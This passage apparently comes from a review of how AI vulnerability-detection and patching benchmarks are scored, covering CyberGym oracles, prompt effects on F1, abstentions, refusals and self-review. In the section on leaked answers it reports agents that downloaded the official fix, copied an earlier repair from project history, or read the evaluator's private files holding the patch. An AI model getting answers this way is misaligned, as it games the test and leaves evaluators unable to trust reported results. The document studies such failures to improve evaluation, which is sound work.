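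Wang and colleagues also looked for contamination by comparing each model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. Three of the four models did about equally well on both groups. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But it had only eight successes in the later group, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

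### New flaws among the failures

During the evaluation, the agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed builds. None of these earned credit, but Wang and colleagues found that 35 also crashed the latest versions of the programs. These 35 came from nine previously unknown flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

Other crashes exposed 18 incomplete fixes. In those cases the agent had triggered the recorded flaw, but the oracle rejected the input because the developers had not fully repaired the program. The researchers replaced the fixed builds for these tasks with later versions.

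In a later open search of 431 projects, using the level 0 set-up, GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. This brought the total to 34. Of these, 24 were null-pointer errors or stack overflows (in which a program runs out of the memory set aside for nested function calls). Such flaws often let an attacker crash a program but do little else.

The researchers call CyberGym a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 also did better on the reproduction task, but two models are too few to show that. Two unrelated tests would rank two models in the same order half the time by chance.

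### Passing with the wrong flaw

An input can also pass CyberGym's test without triggering the recorded flaw. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined a complete level 1 run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. They compared each crash report with the one from the saved input. When the two didn't match, a language model usually traced the cause of the crash in the source code. They found that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different flaw and that the evidence for another ten was insufficient. Without these 99, the score falls to 78.8%.

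This can happen when the two builds differ by more than one repair. In a task based on HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, the recorded flaw was in one part of the code that reads fonts. GLM-5.3's input caused a crash because a check was missing in another part. The fixed build included a separate repair for that check, so the input crashed only the vulnerable build and was graded as a pass.

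Ding and Wu also checked whether each task's description, patch and builds matched its saved crash report, and found inconsistencies in 338 tasks. In 110 of them, the description and the patch both pointed to a flaw other than the one in the crash report, so an agent that followed the description would look for the wrong flaw. In another 178, the fixed build seemed to retain part of the recorded flaw. Wrong-flaw passes made up 50 of 234 passes (21%) on the inconsistent tasks, compared with 39 of 1,052 (4%) on the rest.

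The lower score of 78.8% isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because it corrects only errors that favoured the model. Another 149 of GLM-5.3's inputs crashed both builds and received no credit. Some of these probably triggered the recorded flaw along a path that the fix had left open. If all of them did, the corrected score would be about 89%. The true figure therefore lies between 79% and 89% if the audit's other verdicts are right. Those verdicts came largely from language models, and most checks on task materials involved reading the code without running it.

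Incomplete fixes are a problem for other benchmarks too. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automatic repair, describes inputs that still trigger the same vulnerability after the official fix. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEC-bench Pro*, argue that the two-build rule especially penalises strong agents, since they may find paths that the developers missed. Their benchmark contains 344 flaws from two browser engines and the Linux kernel. It runs each input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest builds, and a language model then judges whether the target flaw caused the crash. The judge had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. This brings back the AI grader that execution was meant to replace, but the grader now uses the results of three runs instead of only a written explanation.

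### What a crash cannot show

Sanitizers mainly detect mistakes in handling memory. They won't detect a flaw that lets one user of a website read another's records, because the program keeps running normally. CyberGym's oracle would miss most of the flaws that Semgrep's researchers looked for in Python web applications.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and defend the choice. They cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that memory-safety flaws make up over 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, and note that sanitizers detect such flaws reliably. These are good reasons to test for them, but all three companies maintain large amounts of C and C++ code, so the figure is weak evidence about web applications or software in other languages. The researchers list logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses as future work.

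Detecting flaws that cause no crash requires other oracles, which someone has to write. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark for repairing Python code, uses one set of tests to check whether an attack still works and another to check whether the program still functions correctly. It includes only vulnerabilities with some sign of a public demonstration and exactly one fix commit, so it too is likely to lack flaws that are hard to demonstrate.

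Grading by execution also gives no credit for a correct analysis without a working input. In CyberGym, agents using GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on about 10% of the tasks whose saved input was longer than 100 bytes, and those tasks make up two-thirds of the benchmark. Long inputs tend to have complicated file formats, so a CyberGym score partly measures skill at producing valid files.

Wang and colleagues chose reproduction because running the program checks it reliably and because it is valuable in itself. They cite a study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. Those are fair reasons to choose the task, but a failed reproduction still isn't good evidence that the model missed the flaw. Giving partial credit would help, as SWE-Test does for inputs that reach the right function.

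The opposite error is also possible, because a crash proves that the flaw exists but not that the model understood it. *SEC-bench Pro* criticises benchmarks built on fuzzing because an agent may succeed by altering the bytes of an input instead of reasoning about the code.

### Crediting any real flaw

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CyberGym, accepts real flaws other than the target flaw. The agent gets a codebase with no description of a flaw and must find one, produce an input that triggers it and write a patch. It succeeds if its input crashes the program, its patch stops the crash and the project's own tests still pass. A further check, which doesn't affect success, runs the saved input for the target flaw on the patched program to see whether the agent fixed that flaw.

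The table shows both results on 920 tasks, with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Each model ran in its own company's scaffold.

| Model | Fixed any flaw | Also fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |

Counting only the recorded flaw would have excluded about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes. It would also have brought the models' scores much closer together, since GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points in the first column but by less than two in the second.

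The broader rule's drawback is that an agent can succeed by finding the easiest flaw in the program. The 920 tasks come from only 139 projects, so one easy flaw that remained in several versions could earn credit more than once. *CyberGym-E2E* reports both columns, which at least shows how much of a score comes from flaws nobody planned to test.

### When a patch only stops the crash

Patching benchmarks use the same kind of oracle in reverse. The input stays the same, and the model changes the program until the input no longer crashes it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) tests how far such results can be trusted.

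The benchmark contains 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, all chosen because the developers had added or revised tests along with the fix. To grade a patch, the oracle builds the patched program, runs the triggering input ten times in case the crash is intermittent, runs the project's existing tests, and finally runs the tests the developers wrote for the real fix. The agent never sees those last tests.

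One of the bugs, in the programming language PHP, shows why the fourth stage is useful. A function sometimes mistook other kinds of values for text and crashed when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the condition that caused this. Le and colleagues compare their fix with a defensive patch that leaves the condition alone and raises an error just before the unsafe read. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch also rejects some combinations of numbers and text that the function should accept, and only the developers' new test detects this.

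The researchers ran three experiments with the same bugs and scaffold (OpenCode), varying one factor at a time. The first two used Claude Sonnet 4.0. One varied whether the agent received instructions for building and testing the project, and the other varied whether it saw the triggering input. The third compared three models.

| What changed | Bugs | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' tests |
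|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions added | 25 in C/C++ | 72% → 92% | 28% → 36% |
| Build and test instructions added | 62 in Go | 73% → 69% | 40% → 42% |
| Build and test instructions added | 25 in Rust | 80% → 84% | 56% → 56% |
| Triggering input shown as readable code | 62 in Go | 69% → 95% | 42% → 48% |
| Triggering input supplied as a file | 25 in C/C++ | 92% → 92% | 36% → 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 replaced by Opus 4.7 | All 112 | 78% → 90% | 44% → 61% |

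Build instructions helped most in C and C++, probably because those projects have no standard way to build and test their code, whereas Go and Rust do. But the 20-point gain amounts to only five bugs, and each condition was run only once. The evidence that readable code helped in Go is stronger, because the difference there was 16 bugs. The agent can see from that code which function fails and how the program calls it, whereas it can learn little from most of the input files in the C/C++ set.

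Giving the agent more information raised the crash-stopping rate by as much as 26 points with the same model, but the pass rate on the developers' tests never rose by more than eight points in those two experiments. A benchmark that checked only for crashes would have recorded a large improvement in patching, even though most of the additional patches still failed the developers' tests.

The better model improved on both measures, but even with Opus 4.7, 33 of the 101 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but damages a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong for the PHP example, where the defensive patch prevents the unsafe read. The tests check whether a patch does what the developers intended, and a patch can fail them and still remove the vulnerability.

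Other studies differ on how common superficial patches are. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) reviewed 31 GPT-4o patches that stopped crashes in an operating-system kernel and judged 10 plausibly correct, 7 helpful and 14 wrong. Its reviewers counted a patch as wrong if it had little in common with the official one. That may be unfair, since *CyberGym-E2E* found many successful patches that repaired the same cause in a different place. That study describes only "a small fraction" as shallow, meaning that they guard the spot where the crash occurred without fixing the defect. Neither study establishes the true rate, and rerunning the saved input can't either, because the defect may remain reachable by another path, as *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out.

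### Leaked answers and faulty test set-ups

Le and colleagues also traced five distorted results to the test set-up. In three cases, the agent found the answer. One agent downloaded the official fix from the web. Another copied an earlier repair of the same problem from the project's full history. The third could read the evaluator's private files, which included the official patch. A human developer would also search the history, so leaving the answer there is a flaw in the benchmark.

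The other two cases made agents look worse than they were. In one, Claude Code, the scaffold in these case studies, tried to check each command with a second model that the researchers hadn't connected. Each check timed out after about two minutes, which used up time, especially on large projects. In the other, an agent repaired the flaw correctly but also updated the project's tests. Its changes conflicted with the developers' new tests, so the evaluator couldn't install the new tests and counted the correct patch as a failure. Problems of this kind affected up to about 32% of the bugs in a full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' versions.

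Le and colleagues reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets used for patching, including five used to test AI agents. None of those five dealt with all nine problems on the researchers' list, and none of the 13 blocked internet access at the network level.

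## How the wording of the instruction changes the score

Even when the code, answer key and grading rule stay the same, rewording the instruction can raise a model's score. The model may get better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or it may just become readier to report a vulnerability, whatever the code contains. Common measures such as F1 don't separate these two effects.

### Readiness to report and discrimination

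Suppose evaluators show a model 100 vulnerable functions and their 100 repaired versions, once with prompt A and once with prompt B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Repaired functions flagged | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Recall | 60% | 40% |
| Precision | 55% | 67% |
| F1 | 57% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Gap between the two flag rates | 10 points | 20 points |

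Prompt A scores higher on recall and F1, but the model distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code better with prompt B. Prompt A produces 20 more correct reports than prompt B, but also 30 more false alarms.

The evaluators could beat prompt A by adding random guesses to prompt B's results. If they also flagged a random three-eighths of the functions that the model cleared under B, the expected totals would be 62.5 vulnerable and 50 repaired functions flagged. That is more correct reports than A produces, with the same number of false alarms, and it gives an F1 of 59%. Prompt A's F1 is therefore higher than prompt B's only because the model flags more functions under A.

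The gap between the flag rates for vulnerable and safe functions measures how well a model tells the two apart. On pairs, the gap equals the net score, because a pair with both versions flagged adds equally to both rates and cancels out, leaving the correct pairs minus the reversed ones. When half the functions are vulnerable, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, so it also rewards telling them apart. On other sets, evaluators can use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of safe functions cleared. Steenhoek, Alam and colleagues chose this measure for *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) because F1 favoured models that gave almost everything the same label. Seven of their 11 models gave the same verdict at least 75% of the time.

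Models also differ in how readily they flag code as vulnerable when they receive the same prompt. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models with one prompt, and the models flagged from 3% to 100% of the functions. In *SecVulEval* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 flagged 76% and 73% of the vulnerable functions, but with lower precision than the open-source models.

### PromptAudit

Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues (2026), in *PromptAudit*, measured what happens when only the prompt changes. They drew 1,000 CVEs at random from CVEfixes and took the files that each fix had changed, before and after the fix. This gave 6,074 samples in 16 programming languages, half of them with the label "vulnerable". The five models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and had about seven billion parameters each: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Falcon, Gemma and Mistral. All of them ran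 with the same settings, and the same program extracted their verdicts. The researchers compared five strategies, each represented by one prompt:

- Zero-shot prompting gives only the instruction.
- Few-shot prompting adds some labelled examples.
- Chain of thought asks the model to reason step by step.
- Adaptive reasoning asks for detailed reasoning only if the code is complex.
- Self-consistency voting runs the adaptive prompt five times and takes the majority verdict.

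The table gives averages over the five models. The share of repaired code that the models flagged comes from the study's published counts. An abstention is a reply without a readable verdict, and effective F1 is F1 multiplied by the share of samples that received a verdict.

| Strategy | Recall | Repaired code flagged | Accuracy | Abstention | F1 | Effective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 41.3% | 41.6% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
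| Few-shot | 43.3% | 41.7% | 47.6% | 11.1% | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Chain of thought | 45.9% | 45.1% | 48.3% | 7.3% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Adaptive reasoning | 21.3% | 21.5% | 46.4% | 10.7% | 28.7% | 25.4% |
| Voting | 37.0% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 55.2% | 42.0% | 19.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting produced the highest recall, accuracy and F1 and the fewest abstentions, but it also led the models to flag more repaired code than any other strategy did. The models barely distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code under any prompt. Recall ranged from 6% to 86% across the 25 combinations of model and strategy, but the rates at which a model flagged vulnerable and repaired code never differed by more than four percentage points.

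The effect is clearest for Gemma. Chain of thought raised its F1 from 11% to 45% by making it flag more files, both vulnerable and repaired. Its recall rose from 6% to 42%, while the share of repaired files it flagged rose from 5% to 44%. CodeLlama with the zero-shot prompt had the highest F1 in the study, 63%, but it flagged 86% of the vulnerable files and 89% of the repaired ones. Answering "vulnerable" for every file would give a higher F1, 67%.

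The choice of prompt could also reverse a ranking. Mistral had a higher F1 score than DeepSeek-Coder with the zero-shot prompt (47% to 31%) but a lower one with the few-shot prompt (42% to 51%). Researchers who used only one of these prompts could have presented the result as a difference between the models.

Camarato and colleagues compare the prompt to a hidden decision threshold, and their data fit that description well. The data give weaker support to the claim that wording cannot improve a model's ability to distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. The dataset labels about three files per CVE as vulnerable, and, as in other datasets built from fix commits, many of those files probably don't contain the flaw. Even a perfect detector couldn't tell the versions of such a file from before and after the fix apart. The models are also small and old, and a different prompt for the same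 strategy might have produced other results.

The study also didn't test step-by-step reasoning fairly. The models had to put the verdict on the first line, and a language model writes in order, so any written reasoning came too late to affect the verdict. The differences must come from the wording of the prompts. When the researchers moved the verdict to the last line in a test on 1,232 of the samples, average abstention rose from 9.2% to 32.6%, and effective F1 fell from 34.7% to 24.8%. Replies could contain at most 250 tokens, so many probably ended before the verdict.

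### Why adaptive reasoning and voting scored worse

The models flagged code as vulnerable less often with adaptive reasoning than with chain of thought. Recall fell from 69% to 28% for CodeLlama, 54% to 22% for Falcon, 42% to 6% for Gemma and 42% to 28% for Mistral, but stayed at 23% for DeepSeek-Coder. The models also flagged less repaired code, so their ability to distinguish it from vulnerable code declined little or not at all. Falcon also abstained on 48% of samples, up from 27%.

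Camarato and colleagues suggest that the models interpreted the instruction to reason selectively as meaning they should call code safe unless the evidence was strong. This is plausible, but the researchers did not check the replies for it. The effect was also less consistent in the 1,232-sample test. With the verdict still on the first line, CodeLlama's F1 in that test was 63% with adaptive reasoning and 61% with chain of thought, compared with 36% and 57% on the full set.

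Voting appears to have failed for a different reason. It left more than half of the samples without a verdict, which the researchers attribute to disagreement among the five answers. Disagreement alone can't explain this. With only two possible verdicts, five readable answers always produce a majority, so each sample without a verdict must have had at least one unreadable answer.

Gemma's results make the explanation even harder to accept. All of its single answers to the adaptive prompt were readable, but voting on five answers to the same prompt left 39% of the samples without a verdict. Voting also flagged 49% of the vulnerable files, compared with 6% for the single answers. If the five answers had been like the single ones, fewer than 10% of those files could have received three votes for "vulnerable".

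In the 1,232-sample test where models gave the verdict first, voting had almost no effect. Each model's F1 was within two points of its score with a single adaptive answer, and Gemma abstained on only 0.1% of samples. The collapse on the full set therefore probably comes from a fault or an unreported difference in the set-up. The smaller test suggests that voting mostly repeats the verdicts a model would give in a single answer to the same prompt, as expected when its answers barely vary.

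### SecLLMHolmes

An older benchmark, SecLLMHolmes, gives better evidence that a prompt can help a model tell vulnerable code from repaired code. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) describe it in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. It has 228 code samples: 48 short programs written by hand, 30 samples from real projects, and 150 altered versions. The researchers tried 17 prompts on the 48 short programs, half of which were repaired versions. Every prompt named the type of weakness to look for.

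GPT-4 judged 27 of the 48 programs correctly when the prompt only asked whether the weakness was present, and 43 with each of its four best prompts. Greater readiness to report weaknesses couldn't have caused this improvement, since always answering "vulnerable" would get 24 right. The gap between how often GPT-4 flagged programs with the weakness and how often it flagged those without it grew from about 13 percentage points to 79.

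The four best prompts all included worked examples of the same weakness, so they added information as well as changing the wording. But GPT-4 also got 41 right with a prompt that contained no examples and asked it to follow the stages of a human expert's review. With that same prompt, CodeLlama 34B got only 20 right out of the 46 programs it answered, compared with 29 out of 48 for the simple question.

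The gain from 27 to 43 is probably somewhat larger than the true effect of a good prompt. The researchers chose the best of 17 prompts by their scores on the same 48 programs, and some of the difference between prompts must be luck. The programs were also much simpler than real software. Ullah and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for automatic detection, partly because they so often flagged repaired code.

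### What changed with later models

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven newer models on 33 pairs from SecLLMHolmes. Qwen3-8B had the highest pair score, 24%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 15%, while GPT-5.2 scored only 6%. These scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4's earlier results, because the newer test includes real as well as hand-written code, its prompt doesn't name the weakness, and the pair score is stricter than accuracy. The sample is also small, so Qwen3-8B's 24% represents only eight successes.

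*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models with five prompts, ranging from a two-word request to detailed instructions with a four-step procedure. The models searched the full code of four plugins (add-ons) for the website software WordPress, each with one known vulnerability. Each model ran three times on each plugin with each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known vulnerability in 38 of 60 runs (63%), and no other model exceeded 48%. In one plugin, no model ever found the vulnerability, so all 38 of Opus 4.6's successes came from the 45 runs on the other three.

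In tests by Neef and colleagues, detailed instructions made little difference overall, although Qwen 3.5 did better with them and GPT-5.4 did better without them. Naming the type of vulnerability helped more. The type is a hint, like the CWE in *BountyBench*, so the improvement came from added information as much as from wording. Opus 4.6 and the Qwen models also reported fewer findings when the prompt named the type, which suggests that they became more focused rather than simply more willing to report. But most of the more than 1,600 findings were not checked, so the effect of the prompts on precision is unknown. An international joint test, which also varied other parts of the set-up, found that the prompt had no significant effect.

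Studies disagree most about whether to include examples in the prompt. Ullah and colleagues found that examples significantly improved results, and *QuiLL* (2025) reports better accuracy and reasoning with examples for every model tested. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) compared 22 models and found prompts without examples more effective. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found that examples helped one of four models and hurt the other three. The studies used different models, examples and measures, so these results don't support a general rule.

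The effect of a prompt can also depend on the kind of test. Steenhoek and colleagues showed models vulnerable functions together with their repaired versions as examples. This beat other ways of choosing examples in 73% of comparisons when the test functions were unrelated, but in only 45% when the test itself consisted of pairs. In a pilot study, the researchers also got better results by asking whether a function was "buggy" than by asking whether it was "vulnerable".

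*From Lab to Reality* also gives a real case in which F1 and discrimination moved in opposite directions. Asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reason step by step raised its F1 on readable answers but lowered its pair score.

A model may hold information about a flaw that its verdicts don't reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal numbers that open models compute while reading a function. On 564 pairs whose two versions had nearly the same length, the probe correctly picked the version more likely to be vulnerable 78% of the time with the median model, compared with 64% for a method based only on which words occurred. For the six models on which the researchers compared the methods using the full set of 1,000 pairs, the written verdicts ranked the versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time.

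The probe's result doesn't show that a better prompt would produce better verdicts. The probe was trained on labelled pairs, and it seems to have learned largely to recognise the kind of code that repairs add. When the repair removed code instead, its median accuracy was 55%, close to guessing.

### Replies without a verdict

The prompt also affects how often the model gives an answer the grader can read. Suppose a model correctly judges 50 of 100 vulnerable functions and 50 of 100 repaired ones, and gives no verdict on the rest. Its score depends on how the evaluators count the missing verdicts.

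| Treatment of a missing verdict | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count it as wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Read it as "not vulnerable" | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Read it as "vulnerable" | 75% | 100% | 80% |

Counting a missing reply as "not vulnerable" is especially misleading when most of the code is safe, because a model that never replied would have high accuracy.

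Published studies treat replies without a verdict differently. Ullah and colleagues calculate accuracy only over answered questions and report the response rate separately. Steenhoek and colleagues count a reply without a clear yes or no as wrong. Camarato and colleagues count an abstention on vulnerable code as an error in their accuracy figure but leave out abstentions on repaired code, so the model in the example would score 67%. Effective F1 penalises abstentions on vulnerable code twice, because they lower both recall and the share of samples with a verdict. In the example, F1 is 67% and effective F1 is 33%. A reader can't calculate one of these figures from another without knowing how many verdicts are missing for vulnerable code and how many for repaired code.

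Some replies contain a verdict that the grading program can't find. The program in *PromptAudit* first checks the line where the verdict should be, then looks for explicit statements such as a final answer, and finally searches the whole reply for words such as "safe" or "exploitable". If the evidence conflicts, it records no verdict. Even with these three checks, Falcon had no readable verdict for 32% of the samples with the zero-shot prompt. VulnLLM-R-7B, a model trained for security work, often used the answer format from its training instead of the one Cichoń and Dmitruk requested, and their program missed 27% of its verdicts. When AI models read the replies instead, its pair score rose from about 7% to 12%.

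AI models can find such verdicts when they read the replies, but they also supply verdicts where none exist. Cichoń and Dmitruk had three models read about 5,200 replies that had no verdict line, and the models gave a verdict for at least 99.7% of them. In a separate check, Grok 4.3 received 86 empty replies and labelled every one "not vulnerable". Each of those labels would count as correct if the function had been repaired.

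Replies can also lack a verdict because the evaluators' token limit cuts them off. PrimeVul's published settings use a limit of 1,024 tokens, and with that limit 19.3% of GPT-5.2's replies had no verdict line. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, every reply had one. On the 90 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested with both limits, the pair score rose from 6.7% to 8.9% with the higher limit, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

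### Refusals

Evaluators have to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or exclude it from the score. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, its success rate is 40% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refusals as failures on Cybench, a set of security exercises, and reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, excludes refusals and technical errors from its pass rate.

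The count of refusals depends on how evaluators identify them. *Beyond Success Rate* looks for phrases of apology or inability in replies that don't use a tool, and for signals that the provider's content filter was triggered. It acknowledges that the phrase search is only a rule of thumb. *BioSecBench-Refusal* uses an AI model to identify some refusals from the full record of a run, and counts blocks by the provider separately from refusals by the model.

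Which prompt looks best can depend on whether unanswered programs count towards the score. In SecLLMHolmes, Google's codechat-bison answered all 48 programs with one prompt and got 31 right (65%). With another prompt, which included examples, it answered only 36 and got 27 right, which is 75% of the answered programs but 56% of all 48. Ullah and colleagues found that, with examples in the prompt, the model gave no answers for two of the eight types of weakness, so the 75% covers a narrower test than the 65%.

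## Asking the model to justify, check or continue

Evaluators often keep the question the same but add an instruction asking for more work on the answer. They may ask the model to give evidence for each finding, to review its answer (alone or with a second model), or to continue after it has stopped. Each instruction should reduce one kind of error but can introduce another.

| Added instruction | Error it should reduce | Error it can introduce |
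|---|---|---|
| Give evidence for each finding | False alarms that the model can't support | Dropping real flaws that are hard to prove, or arguing well for false ones |
| Review the answer | Mistakes in the first answer | Abandoning correct verdicts |
| Carry on after stopping | Flaws missed because the search ended early | Reporting weak findings to have something to show |

A review that covers only the reported findings can remove false alarms but can't recover a flaw the model never reported, so recall can only stay the same or fall.

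### ZeroPath's test of Opus 4.6

In April 2026, Walker tested Claude Opus 4.6 in four such set-ups for ZeroPath, a company that sells vulnerability detection. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the differences between the set-ups are now more useful than the scores.

The model received one function at a time from 435 PrimeVul pairs and listed any flaws it found. It gave no evidence in the first set-up, limited evidence in the second, and an extensive, structured justification of each flaw in the third. The fourth added a verification agent that judged the findings, after which the model had to revise or drop them. Walker ran each set-up three times on all the pairs. The percentages in the table are medians of the three runs, except the gap, which is the difference between the two rows above it.

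| | No justification | Limited | Extensive | Extensive, with verification agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair score | 13.6% | 19.3% | 20.1% | 23.2% |
| Strict pair score | 8.7% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Recall | 27.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 63.4% | 52.2% | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| Repaired functions flagged | 52.4% | 36.6% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Gap between the two flag rates | 11.0 points | 15.6 points | 16.9 points | 14.0 points |
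| Pairs right in all three runs | 44 | 66 | 64 | 49 |
| Pairs right in at least one run | 78 | 105 | 117 | 175 |

A function counts as flagged if the model reports any finding in it, but the strict pair score also requires every finding in the vulnerable version to relate to the CVE. Recall is the share of pairs in which the model reports the recorded flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one.

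Asking for evidence improved the results mainly by reducing false alarms. Requiring even limited justification cut the share of repaired functions flagged from 52.4% to 36.6%, while recall, the share of vulnerable functions flagged, fell by only two points. Because the gap between the two rates widened, the instruction seems to have made the model better at distinguishing vulnerable functions from repaired ones, as well as less likely to flag functions overall.

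The verification agent's contribution is more doubtful. It raised the pair score by three points over extensive justification alone, but the strict score by less than one. The model also flagged more repaired functions with the agent than without it, although a check on findings should remove false alarms. Subtracting the gap from the pair score gives the approximate share of reversed pairs, in which the model flagged only the repaired version. That share was about 3% with extensive justification and about 9% with the agent. With the agent, the model thus gave the two versions different verdicts more often, both correctly and in reverse.

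The agent also seems to have added a lot of randomness. A typical run with it got about 101 pairs right, but only 49 pairs were right in all three runs. With limited justification, a typical run got about 84 right, and 66 were right every time. This instability isn't visible in the agent's overall pair score, which stayed between 23.1% and 25.3% across the three runs.

Opus 4.6 also graded its own findings, with access to the CVE and the fix. Besides the 52 judgments that Walker compared with an expert's, people checked 50 links that a model had made between findings in the two versions of a function, and all were correct. Samples this small can't rule out an error rate of a few percent, which is more than the difference in recall between the first and last set-ups.

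The test covers only single functions in C, so the model couldn't look for evidence in the code that calls them. The set-ups also differed in how much text the model could write, and the last one used a second agent, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation.

ZeroPath has an interest in concluding that models need larger systems around them, because it sells such a system. In a later post, it cited the test while arguing that the harness is "a bigger part of the story than the model itself". The test can't support that comparison, because it varied the set-up but used only one model. Walker did publish the code and data, and reported that the best-scoring set-up was unstable.

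### What a demand for evidence removes

Asking for evidence can shorten a list of findings without making it more accurate. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a tool that searches web applications for broken access control, meaning flaws that let people see or do things they shouldn't. Its agent examines each route, an address at which the application accepts requests. In a simpler version, the agent only named the type of weakness and gave a reason. In the full version, it also had to state the rule that the route should enforce, identify the code responsible for enforcing it, and describe a request that would break the rule.

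The extra evidence cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77. The tool still found about as many of the 30 known flaws, 19 compared with 18. When an AI model checked a sample of the reports, precision was 50.8% with the evidence and 40.5% without it, but a human reviewer who didn't know the model's answers found no such improvement. Of the 73 findings that both the model and the reviewer interpreted as claims about access control, the reviewer confirmed 42% of those with the evidence and 43% of those without.

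If the reviewer's rates held for all the reports, the average application would yield about 32 real findings with the evidence requirement and 51 without it. The requirement would then have removed real and false findings in similar proportions. The sample is too small to establish this, and recall on 30 known flaws is weak evidence about the other flaws. But the shorter list alone doesn't show that the model's judgment improved.

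A checklist can also make a model too quick to call code safe. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a small pilot in which the model deepseek-chat judged 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step. When it also had to work through a list of safety conditions from a code-analysis program, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list.

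In ordinary code review, asking for an explanation and a repair seems to have the opposite effect. Jin and Chen reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) that richer prompts made models reject more correct programs. Farrag repeated the study with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). These models judged whether short Python and Java programs met written requirements, so the errors in the programs were not necessarily vulnerabilities.

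| What the model had to return | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% |
| Verdict and explanation | 14.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% |

The models accepted only 1.0% of buggy programs with the shortest prompt and 0.8% with the longest, so there was little room for improvement. On correct programs, the longest prompt turned 158 acceptances into rejections and 22 rejections into acceptances, out of 2,537 comparisons. Farrag sampled one answer per prompt, so some of these changes would probably have occurred even with the same prompt, but random variation alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

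Wrong labels made the longer prompt look worse than it was. When Farrag investigated the rejected programs, many that were labeled correct in the benchmark were defective. With corrected labels, the longer prompt raised the rejection rate for correct programs from 3.7% to 5.9%, about two points instead of five. The longer answers were also useful to a developer, because when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. A benchmark that scores only the verdict counts the extra false alarms but ignores the fixes.

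### Self-review and second opinions

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured how many real findings a model discards when it reviews its own work. They ran each of 24 pairings of model and scaffold twice on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. In a separate session, each model then labelled its own findings as true, false, already fixed or uncertain.

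The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports. A later review, which also relied partly on models, judged 680 of them real, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so more than half of the rejections were mistakes. Models often rejected one report of a flaw but kept another, so they lost fewer real findings than the 680 rejected reports. After merging duplicates within each run, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 3,979 real findings kept and 455 lost, which means self-review removed about one real finding in ten. Both totals add up all the runs, so a flaw that several models found counts several times.

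Repeating a review in the same session may be worse than doing it once. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Opus 4.6 wrote them and was also one of the reviewers. Its first review scored an F1 of 27.1%, and a second pass in the same session scored 21.7%, with lower precision and recall. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, which was significantly better than the second pass but not significantly different from the first review.

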